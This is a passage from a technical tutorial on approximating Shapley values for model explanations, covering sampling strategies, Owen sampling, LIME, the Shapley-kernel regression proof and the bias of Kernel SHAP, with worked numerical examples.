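They also compared the estimates with exact values on datasets small enough for exact calculation. About a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000, all the estimates were very close to the exact values. The number of samples needed depended on what the model had learned. A few were enough for a model that had learned nothing, because it returned nearly the same output for every input. The hardest predictions to explain came from a neural network trained on Monks2, where the correct class depends on whether exactly two features have the value 1.

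On a 2 GHz laptop, explanations with this accuracy took almost no time for the smaller datasets and usually less than a minute for the larger ones. The exception was the arrhythmia dataset, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. The average variance was lower than on any other dataset, but there were 279 features to sample and the model was slow to run. A modern computer would be much faster but would need the same number of samples.

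### Sampling some features more than others

Giving every feature the same number of samples is wasteful if some features have much lower variances. In their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first draw a minimum number of samples for every feature and estimate each $\sigma_i$ from them. Each further sample then goes to the feature for which it most reduces the expected error. To minimise the total squared error, this is the feature with the largest value of

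$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i} - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i+1},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of samples the feature has so far. The algorithm updates the estimate of $\sigma_i$ after every draw. In the long run, each feature's share of the samples is proportional to its standard deviation.

Suppose the sampled contributions have a standard deviation of 1 for two features and 0.1 for eight others, and we can draw 1,000 samples in total. With 100 samples per feature, the variances of the ten estimates add up to 0.0208. The adaptive rule allocates about 357 samples to each of the first two features and 36 to each of the others, which reduces the total variance to 0.0078.

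Štrumbelj and Kononenko also tried replacing random numbers with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space more evenly than random points do. They tested this and adaptive allocation, separately and together, on many combinations of datasets and models. Each reduced the error for a given number of samples, but the Sobol sequence helped much less than adaptive allocation, and using both worked best. With adaptive allocation alone, they could explain predictions in real time for models with a few dozen features.

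Adaptive allocation should be especially useful when a model has many features that hardly matter. When Chen and colleagues added 100 irrelevant features to a dataset with ten features, the adaptive methods slowed down the least.

The minimum number of samples shouldn't be too small. In the three-feature example, there is a 20% chance that feature 3 contributes 0 in all of the first four draws. Its estimated variance is then also 0, so the rule never samples it again, and its estimated Shapley value stays at 0 instead of 2.

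### One walk for all the features

The algorithm above runs the model twice per sample, so explaining all $d$ features with $m$ samples each takes $2md$ evaluations. We can save nearly half of them by using each order for every feature. We start from a background row, switch the features to the explained instance's values one at a time in the drawn order, and run the model after each switch. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) proposed a sampling method that reuses orders in this way for cooperative games in general, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*.

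With the order 2, 3, 1 and a background row of zeros, the inputs are $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The model returns 0, 2, 2 and 12, so the contributions are 2 for feature 2, 0 for feature 3 and 10 for feature 1. This takes four evaluations instead of six, because each output in the middle serves as the end of one step and the start of the next. In general, $m$ walks take $m(d+1)$ evaluations. For 30 features and 1,000 orders, that is 31,000 instead of 60,000. (Every walk ends at the explained instance, so we can save almost another thousand by computing $f(x)$ only once.)

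The standard error for each feature is still $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, because each walk gives one random contribution per feature. But the errors of different features are no longer independent. In the example, exactly one feature gets the 6 from the interaction in each walk, so if feature 3 comes last too often, the other two between them come last too rarely.

The contributions in a walk always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, and so do their averages if there is only one background row. With several rows, the estimates add up to the prediction minus the average output for the rows we drew. That average may differ slightly from the baseline.

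Estimates from separate samples don't generally add up to the right total, but we can correct them by dividing the gap equally among the features. Chen and colleagues note that this never increases the overall distance from the true Shapley values and doesn't introduce bias. Suppose the estimates in the example are 6.3, 3.8 and 2.5, which add up to 12.6 instead of 12. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 6.1, 3.6 and 2.3. The estimate for feature 2 gets worse, since its true value is 4, but the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.38 to 0.26.

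The disadvantage of walks is that every feature gets the same number of samples, so we can't use adaptive allocation. Walks are the better choice when most features have similar variances, and separate sampling may be better when only a few of several hundred features matter. (Kernel SHAP reuses evaluations even more, because the value of each coalition affects the estimates for all the features.)

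### Reversed orders

Using each order twice, forwards and backwards, can also reduce the error. The features that come before $i$ in one direction come after it in the other. If $i$ contributes a lot when it comes late and little when it comes early, the errors in the two contributions partly cancel.

For feature 3 in the example, the order 1, 2, 3 gives 6 and its reverse gives 0, so they average 3. The order 2, 1, 3 and its reverse also average 3, while 1, 3, 2 and its reverse both give 0. These three averages have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, whereas the average of two independent orders has a variance of 4. The standard error is therefore 0.20 with 50 reversed pairs, compared with 0.28 with 100 independent orders.

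In general, the variance of a pair's average is $\sigma_i^2(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between its two contributions. Reversing helps when $\rho$ is negative, and here it is −1/2.

If a model has no interactions among more than two features, and there is a single background row, averaging over one order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values for all the features. In a two-way interaction, the feature that comes later in the order gets the whole interaction. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so averaging the two orders gives each feature its correct half. With more background rows, the only remaining error comes from the choice of rows, provided that each order and its reverse use the same row.

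Reversing can also make the estimates worse. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least two of three yes/no features are 1, and 0 otherwise. The explained instance is $(1,1,1)$ and the background row is all zeros. A feature changes the output only if it comes second, and then it also comes second in the reversed order. Each feature's two contributions are therefore always equal, so the second walk adds no information, and the variance of their average is twice what two independent orders would give.

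We can also choose larger sets of orders that differ from each other. Mitchell and colleagues represent orders as points on a sphere, with each order opposite its reverse, and select orders whose points are roughly at right angles to one another. In all their tests, this was more accurate than independent orders or reversed pairs. Chen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that reversed pairs come close to the best of the more complex methods, and reversed pairs are much easier to program.

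### Stratifying by coalition size

Although feature $i$ is equally likely to join a coalition of any size, some sizes will come up more often than others by chance in a small sample of orders. Stratified sampling removes this source of error by fixing the number of samples for each size. It estimates the average contribution $\phi_{i,s}$ to coalitions of size $s$ separately, then averages over the sizes:

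$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{s=0}^{d-1} \phi_{i,s}$$

The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the average variance within each coalition size plus the variance between the averages for different sizes. If every size gets the same number of samples, the second term no longer contributes to the variance of the estimate. In the three-feature example the first term is zero, because feature 3 always contributes 0 to coalitions of size 0 or 1, and 6 to the coalition of size 2. One sample of each size therefore gives the exact answer, as it does for the model that needs two of three features, where reversed orders did badly.

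Stratifying helps less when a contribution depends more on which features are present than on how many. Suppose feature $i$ contributes only if one particular other feature is already known. With 30 features, stratifying reduces the variance by about a third, while pairing each order with its reverse removes it completely.

Contributions may vary more at some sizes than at others, and those sizes should then get more samples. Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017) allocate samples this way in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*. They report gains over the 2009 method of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. We don't know the variances in advance, so we have to estimate them with a first round of sampling.

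Stratification needs at least $d^2$ samples, one for each of the $d$ features at each of $d$ coalition sizes, which becomes awkward with many features. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, reduce the number of evaluations by sharing coalitions among features. They draw a coalition of a given size, then add each missing feature and remove each present one in turn, which gives a contribution for every feature from $d+1$ evaluations. Drawing one coalition of every size still takes $(d+1)^2$ evaluations, or 10,201 with 100 features, and may still leave some features without a sample at some sizes. In a test game with 100 players, it took about 70,000 evaluations per run before at least half the runs had a sample for every player at every size.

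### Owen sampling

There is another way to draw coalitions that doesn't involve orders. Imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $q$, each other feature has arrived before it with probability $q$, independently of the rest. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so the Shapley value is the expected contribution at time $q$, averaged over all arrival times:

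$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g_i(q)\, dq, \qquad g_i(q) = E\big[v(G \cup \{i\}) - v(G)\big]$$

Here $G$ is a random coalition that includes each of the other features with probability $q$. The game theorist Guillermo Owen derived this formula in 1972. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) turned it into an estimator, now called Owen sampling. It takes $Q$ evenly spaced values of $q$, including 0 and 1, draws two random coalitions for each, and averages all the contributions.

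Pollmann and Staudacher prove that this estimator is biased. Their example has the same coalition values as the model that returns 1 if at least two of three features are 1. By symmetry, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3. A feature contributes only if exactly one of the other two is present, so $g_i(q) = 2q(1-q)$. With $Q = 3$, the values of $q$ are 0, 1/2 and 1, and the expected contributions are 0, 1/2 and 0. Their average is 1/6, half the correct value. Drawing more coalitions at each $q$ doesn't help, because the error comes from replacing the integral with an average over three points. The endpoints get too much weight, and they can produce only the empty coalition and the coalition of all the other features.

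The bias shrinks as $Q$ grows. In this example, the expected estimate is 0.300 with 11 values of $q$ and 0.330 with 101. With 101 values, the bias is about 0.003, which hardly matters next to the standard error of about 0.03. Here the bias is proportional to $1/Q$ and the standard error to $1/\sqrt{Q}$, so the bias is a problem mainly when $Q$ is small.

Drawing each $q$ at random, as Chen and colleagues suggest, removes the bias, but it selects coalitions with exactly the same probabilities as random orders do, so there is no reason to draw $q$ at all. It also loses the advantage of even spacing. Pollmann and Staudacher compared the methods on two classic games and on models of diabetes progression, house prices and wine types. Despite its bias, Owen sampling clearly beat the version with random $q$ in all five tests.

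They then divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and drew one random $q$ from each. This estimator is unbiased and was about as accurate as Owen sampling. Stratifying directly by coalition size had the lowest error in every test, because coalition size still varies randomly when $q$ is fixed. They concluded that sampling $q$ first has no benefit when the model is a black box. But the three models had only 8 to 13 features, so it was easy to cover every coalition size. With hundreds of features and a modest number of model evaluations, drawing one $q$ from each interval may be more practical, because every estimate is sure to have the samples it needs.

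A more recent variant, from Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, uses evenly spaced values of $q$ but gives extra weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. They prove that its expected result is a different weighted average of marginal contributions, which matches the Shapley value for models without interactions but not in general. They aim to rank features for a whole dataset rather than estimate Shapley values, and they judge a ranking by how much performance drops when they retrain the model without the top features. By that test, the exact Shapley values gave the best ranking in only one of the four cases where they could compute them.

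## Why a weighted linear regression returns the Shapley values

Shapley sampling estimates each feature's Shapley value as an average of marginal contributions. Kernel SHAP gets all the Shapley values at once, as the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. Lundberg and Lee derived this regression from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an older explanation method that also fits a linear model, by asking how to change it so that it returns Shapley values.

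### LIME

LIME assumes that even a complicated model is roughly linear close to the explained instance. To explain one prediction, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch features on and off and see how the output changes:

1. Split the explained instance into features that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
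2. Choose some features at random to leave on, and switch the others off by deleting the words or greying out the patches.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record the output.
4. Repeat this many times, and give each altered input a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which features were on.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If $S$ is the set of features left on and $v(S)$ is the output, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

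$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi).$$

The proximity weight is $\pi(S) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the original, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues limit an explanation to $K$ words or patches. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so they select features with a lasso and then refit the linear model using only those.

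In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier labeled newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Lundberg and Lee point out that the distance, the proximity weights and the penalty are all heuristic choices. Changing any of them changes the coefficients, and the usual choices don't give Shapley values.

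### The Shapley kernel

LIME's linear model has the same additive form as the explanation model in "From retrained models to conditional expectations", where only the Shapley values have the three required properties (once we include symmetry). So if any version of LIME has those properties, its coefficients must be the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 2 gives such a version. It keeps the squared error, drops the penalty, and gives each coalition of $s$ features the weight

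$$\mu(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)},$$

which they call the Shapley kernel.

For the empty coalition and the full one, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error on these two coalitions would make the total infinite, so the linear model has to match both exactly. With every feature off it returns $\phi_0$, so $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$. With every feature on it must return $v(D)$, so the other coefficients must add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, therefore write the regression with two exact constraints instead of infinite weights. Once we substitute the first constraint, the problem is to minimise

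$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(|S|)\Big(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(D) - v(\varnothing).$$

The remaining constraint is the efficiency axiom.

With four features, the finite weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

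The weight of a single coalition can be very different from the total weight of all coalitions of its size. With 30 features, a coalition of one feature has about 40 million times the weight of a coalition of 15. But there are 155,117,520 coalitions of 15 features and only 30 of one, so the one-feature coalitions together have only about eight times the total weight of the 15-feature coalitions.

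The Shapley kernel gives a coalition with only one feature on the same weight as a coalition with only one feature off, so unlike LIME's weights, it does not measure closeness to the explained instance. Both coalitions help isolate a single feature's effect, either by itself or when all the others are known. The value of a medium-sized coalition mixes the effects of many features, so it is less informative about any particular one.

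Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the solution, so papers scale the kernel differently. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, by Musco and Witter (2024), leaves out the factor $d-1$. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) uses $1/\binom{d-2}{s-1}$, which is $d$ times the Shapley kernel. With four features, this gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1, compared with 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for the Shapley kernel.

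### A proof of the theorem

The proof here broadly follows Musco and Witter's. It removes the constraint, solves the regression, and compares the solution with the Shapley formula.

Let $\Delta = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ be the amount to divide. We start by giving every feature an equal share, and write $a_i$ for the amount by which feature $i$'s coefficient differs from it:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\Delta}{d} + a_i.$$

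The constraint now requires the $a_i$ to add up to zero. The equal shares account for $s\Delta/d$ of the value of a coalition of size $s$, which leaves

$$r(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \frac{s\Delta}{d}$$

for the $a_i$ to fit.

To remove the constraint, we centre the on/off variables. Let $c_i(S)$ be $1 - s/d$ if feature $i$ is in $S$, and $-s/d$ if it is not. For a given coalition these numbers add up to zero. If the $a_i$ also add up to zero, then $\sum_i c_i(S)\,a_i$ equals $\sum_{i\in S} a_i$, so we can minimise

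$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(|S|)\Big(r(S) - \sum_i c_i(S)\,a_i\Big)^2$$

instead. Adding the same number to every $a_i$ has no effect on this expression. We can therefore minimise it without any constraint, and then subtract the average from the $a_i$ to make them add up to zero.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $a_i$ is zero. This gives $d$ equations:

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,a_j = b_i, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_S \mu(|S|)\,c_i(S)\,c_j(S), \qquad b_i = \sum_S \mu(|S|)\,c_i(S)\,r(S).$$

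$M$ is called the normal matrix. In an ordinary regression we would have to invert it, but here symmetry makes that unnecessary. The weights depend only on coalition size, so renumbering the features changes nothing. All the diagonal entries of $M$ must therefore be equal, and so must all the others. Call them $p$ and $q$. If the $a_j$ add up to zero, the left-hand side of equation $i$ is

$$p\,a_i + q\sum_{j\neq i}a_j = p\,a_i - q\,a_i = (p-q)\,a_i.$$

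So on vectors whose entries add up to zero, $M$ is just multiplication by $p-q$.

To find $p-q$, we add up the diagonal of $M$. For a coalition of size $s$, the squares of the $c_i(S)$ add up to

$$s\Big(1-\frac{s}{d}\Big)^2 + (d-s)\Big(\frac{s}{d}\Big)^2 = \frac{s(d-s)}{d}.$$

There are $\binom{d}{s}$ such coalitions, each with weight $\mu(s)$. The factors $\binom{d}{s}$ and $s(d-s)$ cancel, so every size contributes $(d-1)/d$. (The kernel therefore gives all sizes equal influence on the centred regression, although their total weights differ.) There are $d-1$ sizes, so the diagonal adds up to $(d-1)^2/d$, and $p = (d-1)^2/d^2$. Each row of $M$ adds up to zero because the $c_j(S)$ do, so $q = -p/(d-1)$. This gives

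$$p - q = \frac{d}{d-1}\,p = \frac{d-1}{d}.$$

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) finds the same factor without centring. The normal matrix then includes an extra multiple of the all-ones matrix, but this term gives zero when multiplied by a vector whose entries sum to zero.

The solution is therefore $a_i = \frac{d}{d-1}\,b_i$. Among the coalitions of any one size, the fraction that contain feature $i$ is $s/d$, so the $c_i(S)$ add up to zero over them. The parts of $r(S)$ that depend only on size therefore cancel, leaving

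$$a_i = \frac{d}{d-1}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(|S|)\,c_i(S)\,v(S).$$

We can now substitute the kernel. If $S$ contains feature $i$, the number multiplying $v(S)$ is

$$\frac{d}{d-1}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}s(d-s)}\cdot\frac{d-s}{d} = \frac{1}{s\binom{d}{s}} = \frac{(s-1)!\,(d-s)!}{d!}.$$

If it doesn't, the same calculation gives

$$-\frac{1}{(d-s)\binom{d}{s}} = -\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}.$$

These are the numbers that multiply $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula. A coalition $S$ that contains $i$ appears once in the formula, as the result of adding $i$ to the other $s-1$ members, with weight $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$. A coalition without $i$ also appears once, with a minus sign, as the coalition that $i$ joins. The formula also includes the full coalition, with weight $1/d$, and the empty coalition, with weight $-1/d$. These two terms add up to $\Delta/d$, the equal share that we set aside at the start.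 So $\Delta/d + a_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$.

Lundberg and Lee explain the connection more informally, noting that the Shapley value is a difference between two weighted averages, one over the coalitions with the feature and one over those without it, and that least squares can be used to compute averages. In the earlier three-feature example, $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3$, the two averages for feature 1 are 7 and 1, so its Shapley value is 6.

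### Checking the three-feature example

With three features, the Shapley kernel is 1/3 for both sizes, so all six coalitions other than the empty and full ones get the same weight. The baseline is 0 and the prediction is 12, so we need the best fit among coefficients that add up to 12. The Shapley values 6, 4 and 2 give:

| Features on | $v(S)$ | Linear model | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
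| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1, 2 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |

The linear model's output is too high for all six coalitions. It has to equal 12 when all the features are on, so it includes each feature's share of the interaction even when the others are off.

To check that no other coefficients fit better, we can use a result from *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, by Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues. For each feature, we add up the weighted errors of all the coalitions that contain it. These totals are equal at the best fit, because if one feature had a higher total than another, moving a little credit to it from the other would reduce the squared error. Here, feature 1 is in three of the six coalitions, with errors of −2, −4 and −4, so its weighted total is −10/3. Features 2 and 3 have the same total.

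Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the solution with any weights that depend only on coalition size. To apply it to the example, we add up the values of the coalitions of one or two features that contain each feature. The sums are 14 for feature 1, 10 for feature 2 and 6 for feature 3, so their average is 10. Each feature gets an equal share of the total, which is 4, plus half the difference between its sum and the average. The coefficients are $4 + 4/2 = 6$, $4 + 0 = 4$ and $4 - 4/2 = 2$.

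### What LIME's weights return

When LIME's kernel is very wide, every altered input gets almost the same weight. Suppose we also leave out the penalty and switch each feature off with probability 1/2. With enough samples, LIME then fits a linear model to all eight coalitions with equal weights and no constraints.

Each coefficient is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) similarly finds that with a wide kernel, a patch gets a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher when the patch is present. For feature 1 in the example, the averages are 6.5 and 1, so the coefficient is 5.5. The other two coefficients are 3.5 and 1.5, and the intercept is −1.5. For the explained instance, this linear model predicts $-1.5 + 5.5 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 9$, but the original model predicts 12.

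These coefficients are Banzhaf values, which give every coalition equal weight when averaging a feature's marginal contributions. Feature 1 completes the product $x_1x_2x_3$ in only one of the four coalitions it can join, so it gets a quarter of the 6 from the interaction. The Shapley value gives that coalition a weight of 1/3 instead.

In this example, the Shapley regression differs from the equally weighted one only in the weight it gives to the empty and full coalitions. We can see the effect by raising that weight and keeping the other six at 1/3:

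| Weight of the empty and full coalitions | Coefficients | Prediction with all features off | Prediction with all features on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 | −1.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.8, 3.8, 1.8 | −1.2 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 5.98, 3.98, 1.98 | −0.24 | 11.69 |
| 100 | 6.00, 4.00, 2.00 | −0.03 | 11.97 |
| infinite | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 12 |

The constraints alone aren't enough when there are more than three features. Suppose a model with four features returns $12x_1x_2x_3$ and ignores $x_4$. The explained instance is all ones and the background row is all zeros. Fitting a linear model to all the coalitions gives:

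| Weights | Constraints | Features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature 4 | Prediction with all features on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | No | 3 each | 0 | 6 |
| Equal | Yes | 3.75 each | 0.75 | 12 |
| Shapley kernel | Yes | 4 each | 0 | 12 |

With equal weights and the constraints, the coefficients add up to 12, but feature 4 gets credit although it has no effect on the model's output. The Shapley kernel fixes this by giving coalitions of two features half the weight of the others. With four or more features, the kernel's weights are the only ones based solely on coalition size, up to a constant factor, that return the Shapley values for every model.

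Narrowing LIME's kernel doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the squared distance is the number of features switched off, so that each one multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. Weighting all the coalitions this way is equivalent to leaving each feature on independently with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

If a model contains a product of $k$ features, each of them then gets a fraction $p^{k-1}$ of that term, whereas the Shapley value gives it $1/k$. For two features to get half each, $p$ would have to be 1/2, which requires an infinitely wide kernel. For three features to get a third each, $p$ would have to be about 0.58. No single width can therefore give the Shapley values for a model with both kinds of interaction. (Averaging $p^{k-1}$ over all $p$ from 0 to 1 does give $1/k$, which is Owen's formula from the previous section.)

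As the kernel gets narrower, $p$ approaches 1, and each feature in a product gets the whole term. In the three-feature example, the coefficients approach 10, 8 and 6, which are the drops in output from switching off one feature at a time. LIME's usual settings for tables are closer to the wide limit. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which grows with the number of features, so even inputs with most features changed keep a substantial weight.

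Limiting the number of features causes a further difference. If we allow only two features in the equally weighted fit, LIME keeps features 1 and 2, with coefficients of 5.5 and 3.5. Feature 3 gets no attribution, although removing it would lower the prediction from 12 to 6.

LIME's coefficients can still describe the model well near an input, because a linear model can fit well there without dividing the prediction exactly among the features. Someone who wants to know what happens when a few words are deleted may prefer a narrow kernel. But LIME's coefficients are a different quantity from the Shapley values, and drawing more samples won't remove the difference.

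### Earlier results and other proofs

Game theorists knew about this regression long before SHAP. Faigle and Grabisch (2019), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game*, credit Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau with solving the constrained problem in 1988 for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and with showing that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value. Faigle and Grabisch print that choice as $\binom{d-2}{s-1}$, but the correct weight is its inverse. With four features, the printed version would give coalitions of two features twice the weight of the others instead of half. They also credit Hammer and Holzman with showing that the unconstrained fit with equal weights gives the Banzhaf value.

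Dragan reports in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* that Keane had posed and solved a general weighted least-squares problem of this kind even earlier, in 1968. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they discovered the econometric version while preparing their paper. Their contribution was to connect it with LIME and use it to explain predictions.

A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's paper called the original proof in the supplement "incomplete and hastily written". The accompanying code compared the regression's results with Shapley values for particular models. The reviewer had expected it to compare the formulas' coefficients, which would cover every model with the same number of features. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the issues.

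*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, identifies another gap. Lundberg and Lee replace the infinite weights with a finite number and let it grow. They assume that the best fit then approaches the best fit with infinite weights, which doesn't happen in every minimisation problem. It does here, as the table of increasing weights illustrates, but this needs a proof. The thesis avoids needing this proof by treating the infinite weights as constraints from the start. It uses the constraints to eliminate the intercept and the last coefficient, then solves an ordinary regression for the others.

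The reviewer also outlined a different proof, which *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) carries out in full. The Shapley values and the regression coefficients are both linear functions of the $2^d$ coalition values, so they agree for every value function if they agree whenever one coalition has value 1 and all the others have value 0. For example, with three features, if only the coalition of features 1 and 2 has value 1, both methods give 1/6 to features 1 and 2, and −1/3 to feature 3.

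Geometrically, the list of all $2^d$ coalition values is a point in $2^d$-dimensional space. The linear models that satisfy the constraints form a flat surface in that space, and the regression finds the point on it closest to $v$, using the Shapley kernel to measure distance. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this picture to explain why a regression that also includes products of features can recover the same Shapley values. The models with products form a larger flat surface that contains the first one. Finding the point on the larger surface closest to $v$, and then the point on the smaller surface closest to that, gives the same result as finding the point on the smaller surface closest to $v$ directly. In practice, we can skip the second regression and split the coefficient of each product equally among its features.

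The Shapley values are therefore the solution to more than one regression, as Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) also point out in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. But the exact solution of the linear regression still depends on the values of all $2^d$ coalitions, so the theorem doesn't reduce the computation needed for exact Shapley values. It becomes useful when we fit the regression to only some of the coalitions.

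## Kernel SHAP: fitting the regression to sampled coalitions

Kernel SHAP runs the model on a random sample of coalitions and fits the regression to those. To explain one prediction:

1. Run the model on the explained instance to get $v(D)$, and average its outputs over the background rows to get $v(\varnothing)$. The difference $\Delta = v(D) - v(\varnothing)$ is the amount to divide.
2. Draw a coalition $S$ with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel. The easiest way is to draw a size $s$ from 1 to $d-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, and then pick $s$ features at random.
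3. Compute $v(S)$ by averaging the model's outputs over the background rows, with the features in $S$ set to the explained instance's values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $n$ coalitions.
5. Find the coefficients that add up to $\Delta$ and have the smallest total squared error on the sampled coalitions.

The regression in step 5 gives every draw the same weight because the sampling has already applied the kernel. Coalitions with higher kernel weights tend to be drawn more often, and a coalition drawn twice counts twice.

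Step 3 takes nearly all the computing time. According to the documentation of the R package *kernelshap*, the number of predictions is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 rows, one explanation takes 200,000 model evaluations. At a thousand evaluations per second, this takes a little over three minutes, compared with more than three years for the exact calculation with 30 features and the same background data. Explaining a thousand predictions would still take more than two days. Using fewer background rows also saves time, but it adds its own error.

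### The solution of the sampled regression

Write each sampled coalition as a vector $z_k$ of $d$ zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature in the coalition $S_k$. The data enter the solution only through a matrix and a vector:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n z_k z_k^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\big(v(S_k) - v(\varnothing)\big).$$

The diagonal entry $\hat A_{ii}$ is the fraction of sampled coalitions that contain feature $i$, and $\hat A_{ij}$ is the fraction that contain both $i$ and $j$. The entry $\hat b_i$ adds up $v(S_k) - v(\varnothing)$ over the coalitions that contain $i$, and divides by $n$. Covert and Lee derive the solution with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. With $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of ones, it is

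$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\hat b + \frac{\Delta - \mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b}{\mathbf 1^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\,\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1.$$

The first term is the ordinary least-squares fit without the constraint. Its coefficients generally don't add up to $\Delta$, and the second term distributes the gap among the features.

Take the three-feature model $f(x) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2x_3$ again, with Shapley values of 6, 4 and 2, and suppose we draw only {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Their values are 4, 2 and 4, so

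$$\hat A = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat b = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}8\\2\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unconstrained fit of 4, 2 and 0 matches all three coalitions exactly, but it adds up to 6 instead of 12. The vector $\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1$ is $(0, 3, 3)$, so the missing 6 is split equally between features 2 and 3. The estimates are therefore 4, 5 and 3.

Feature 2 now wrongly ranks above feature 1. The sum is still 12 because the constraint forces it to be, whichever coalitions we draw. Checking the sum can catch programming errors, but it doesn't show whether the individual estimates are accurate.

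The formula requires $\hat A$ to be invertible, so it needs at least $d$ different coalitions. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate the intercept and one coefficient before fitting. This gives the same answer and can work with $d-1$ coalitions.

### Is the estimator biased?

As $n$ grows, $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ approach their expected values, $A$ and $b$. Putting $A$ and $b$ into the formula gives the solution of the full regression, so the estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the Shapley values.

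The estimates are consistent, but they may be biased for a fixed $n$. Although $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are both unbiased, the formula multiplies the inverse of $\hat A$ by $\hat b$. Inverting an unbiased estimate generally introduces bias, and $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ come from the same random coalitions. Covert and Lee could not work out the expected value of $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$, so they left open whether Kernel SHAP is unbiased.

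Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, argue that the Kernel SHAP estimator has no well-defined average for any $n$. There is always some chance that the sampled coalitions don't determine a unique solution, for example because every draw gives the same coalition, and the estimator then has no well-defined value.

In practice we could just draw more coalitions, but some bias can remain even then. Take the four-feature model from the previous section, which returns $12x_1x_2x_3$ and ignores $x_4$, so the Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 0. Suppose we draw three coalitions, the smallest number that can determine the solution, and redraw all three whenever they don't. The estimates, averaged over all possible draws, are −0.09 for feature 4 and 4.03 for each of the others. The standard deviation of the estimate for feature 4 is about 6.7, more than seventy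 times as large as its bias.

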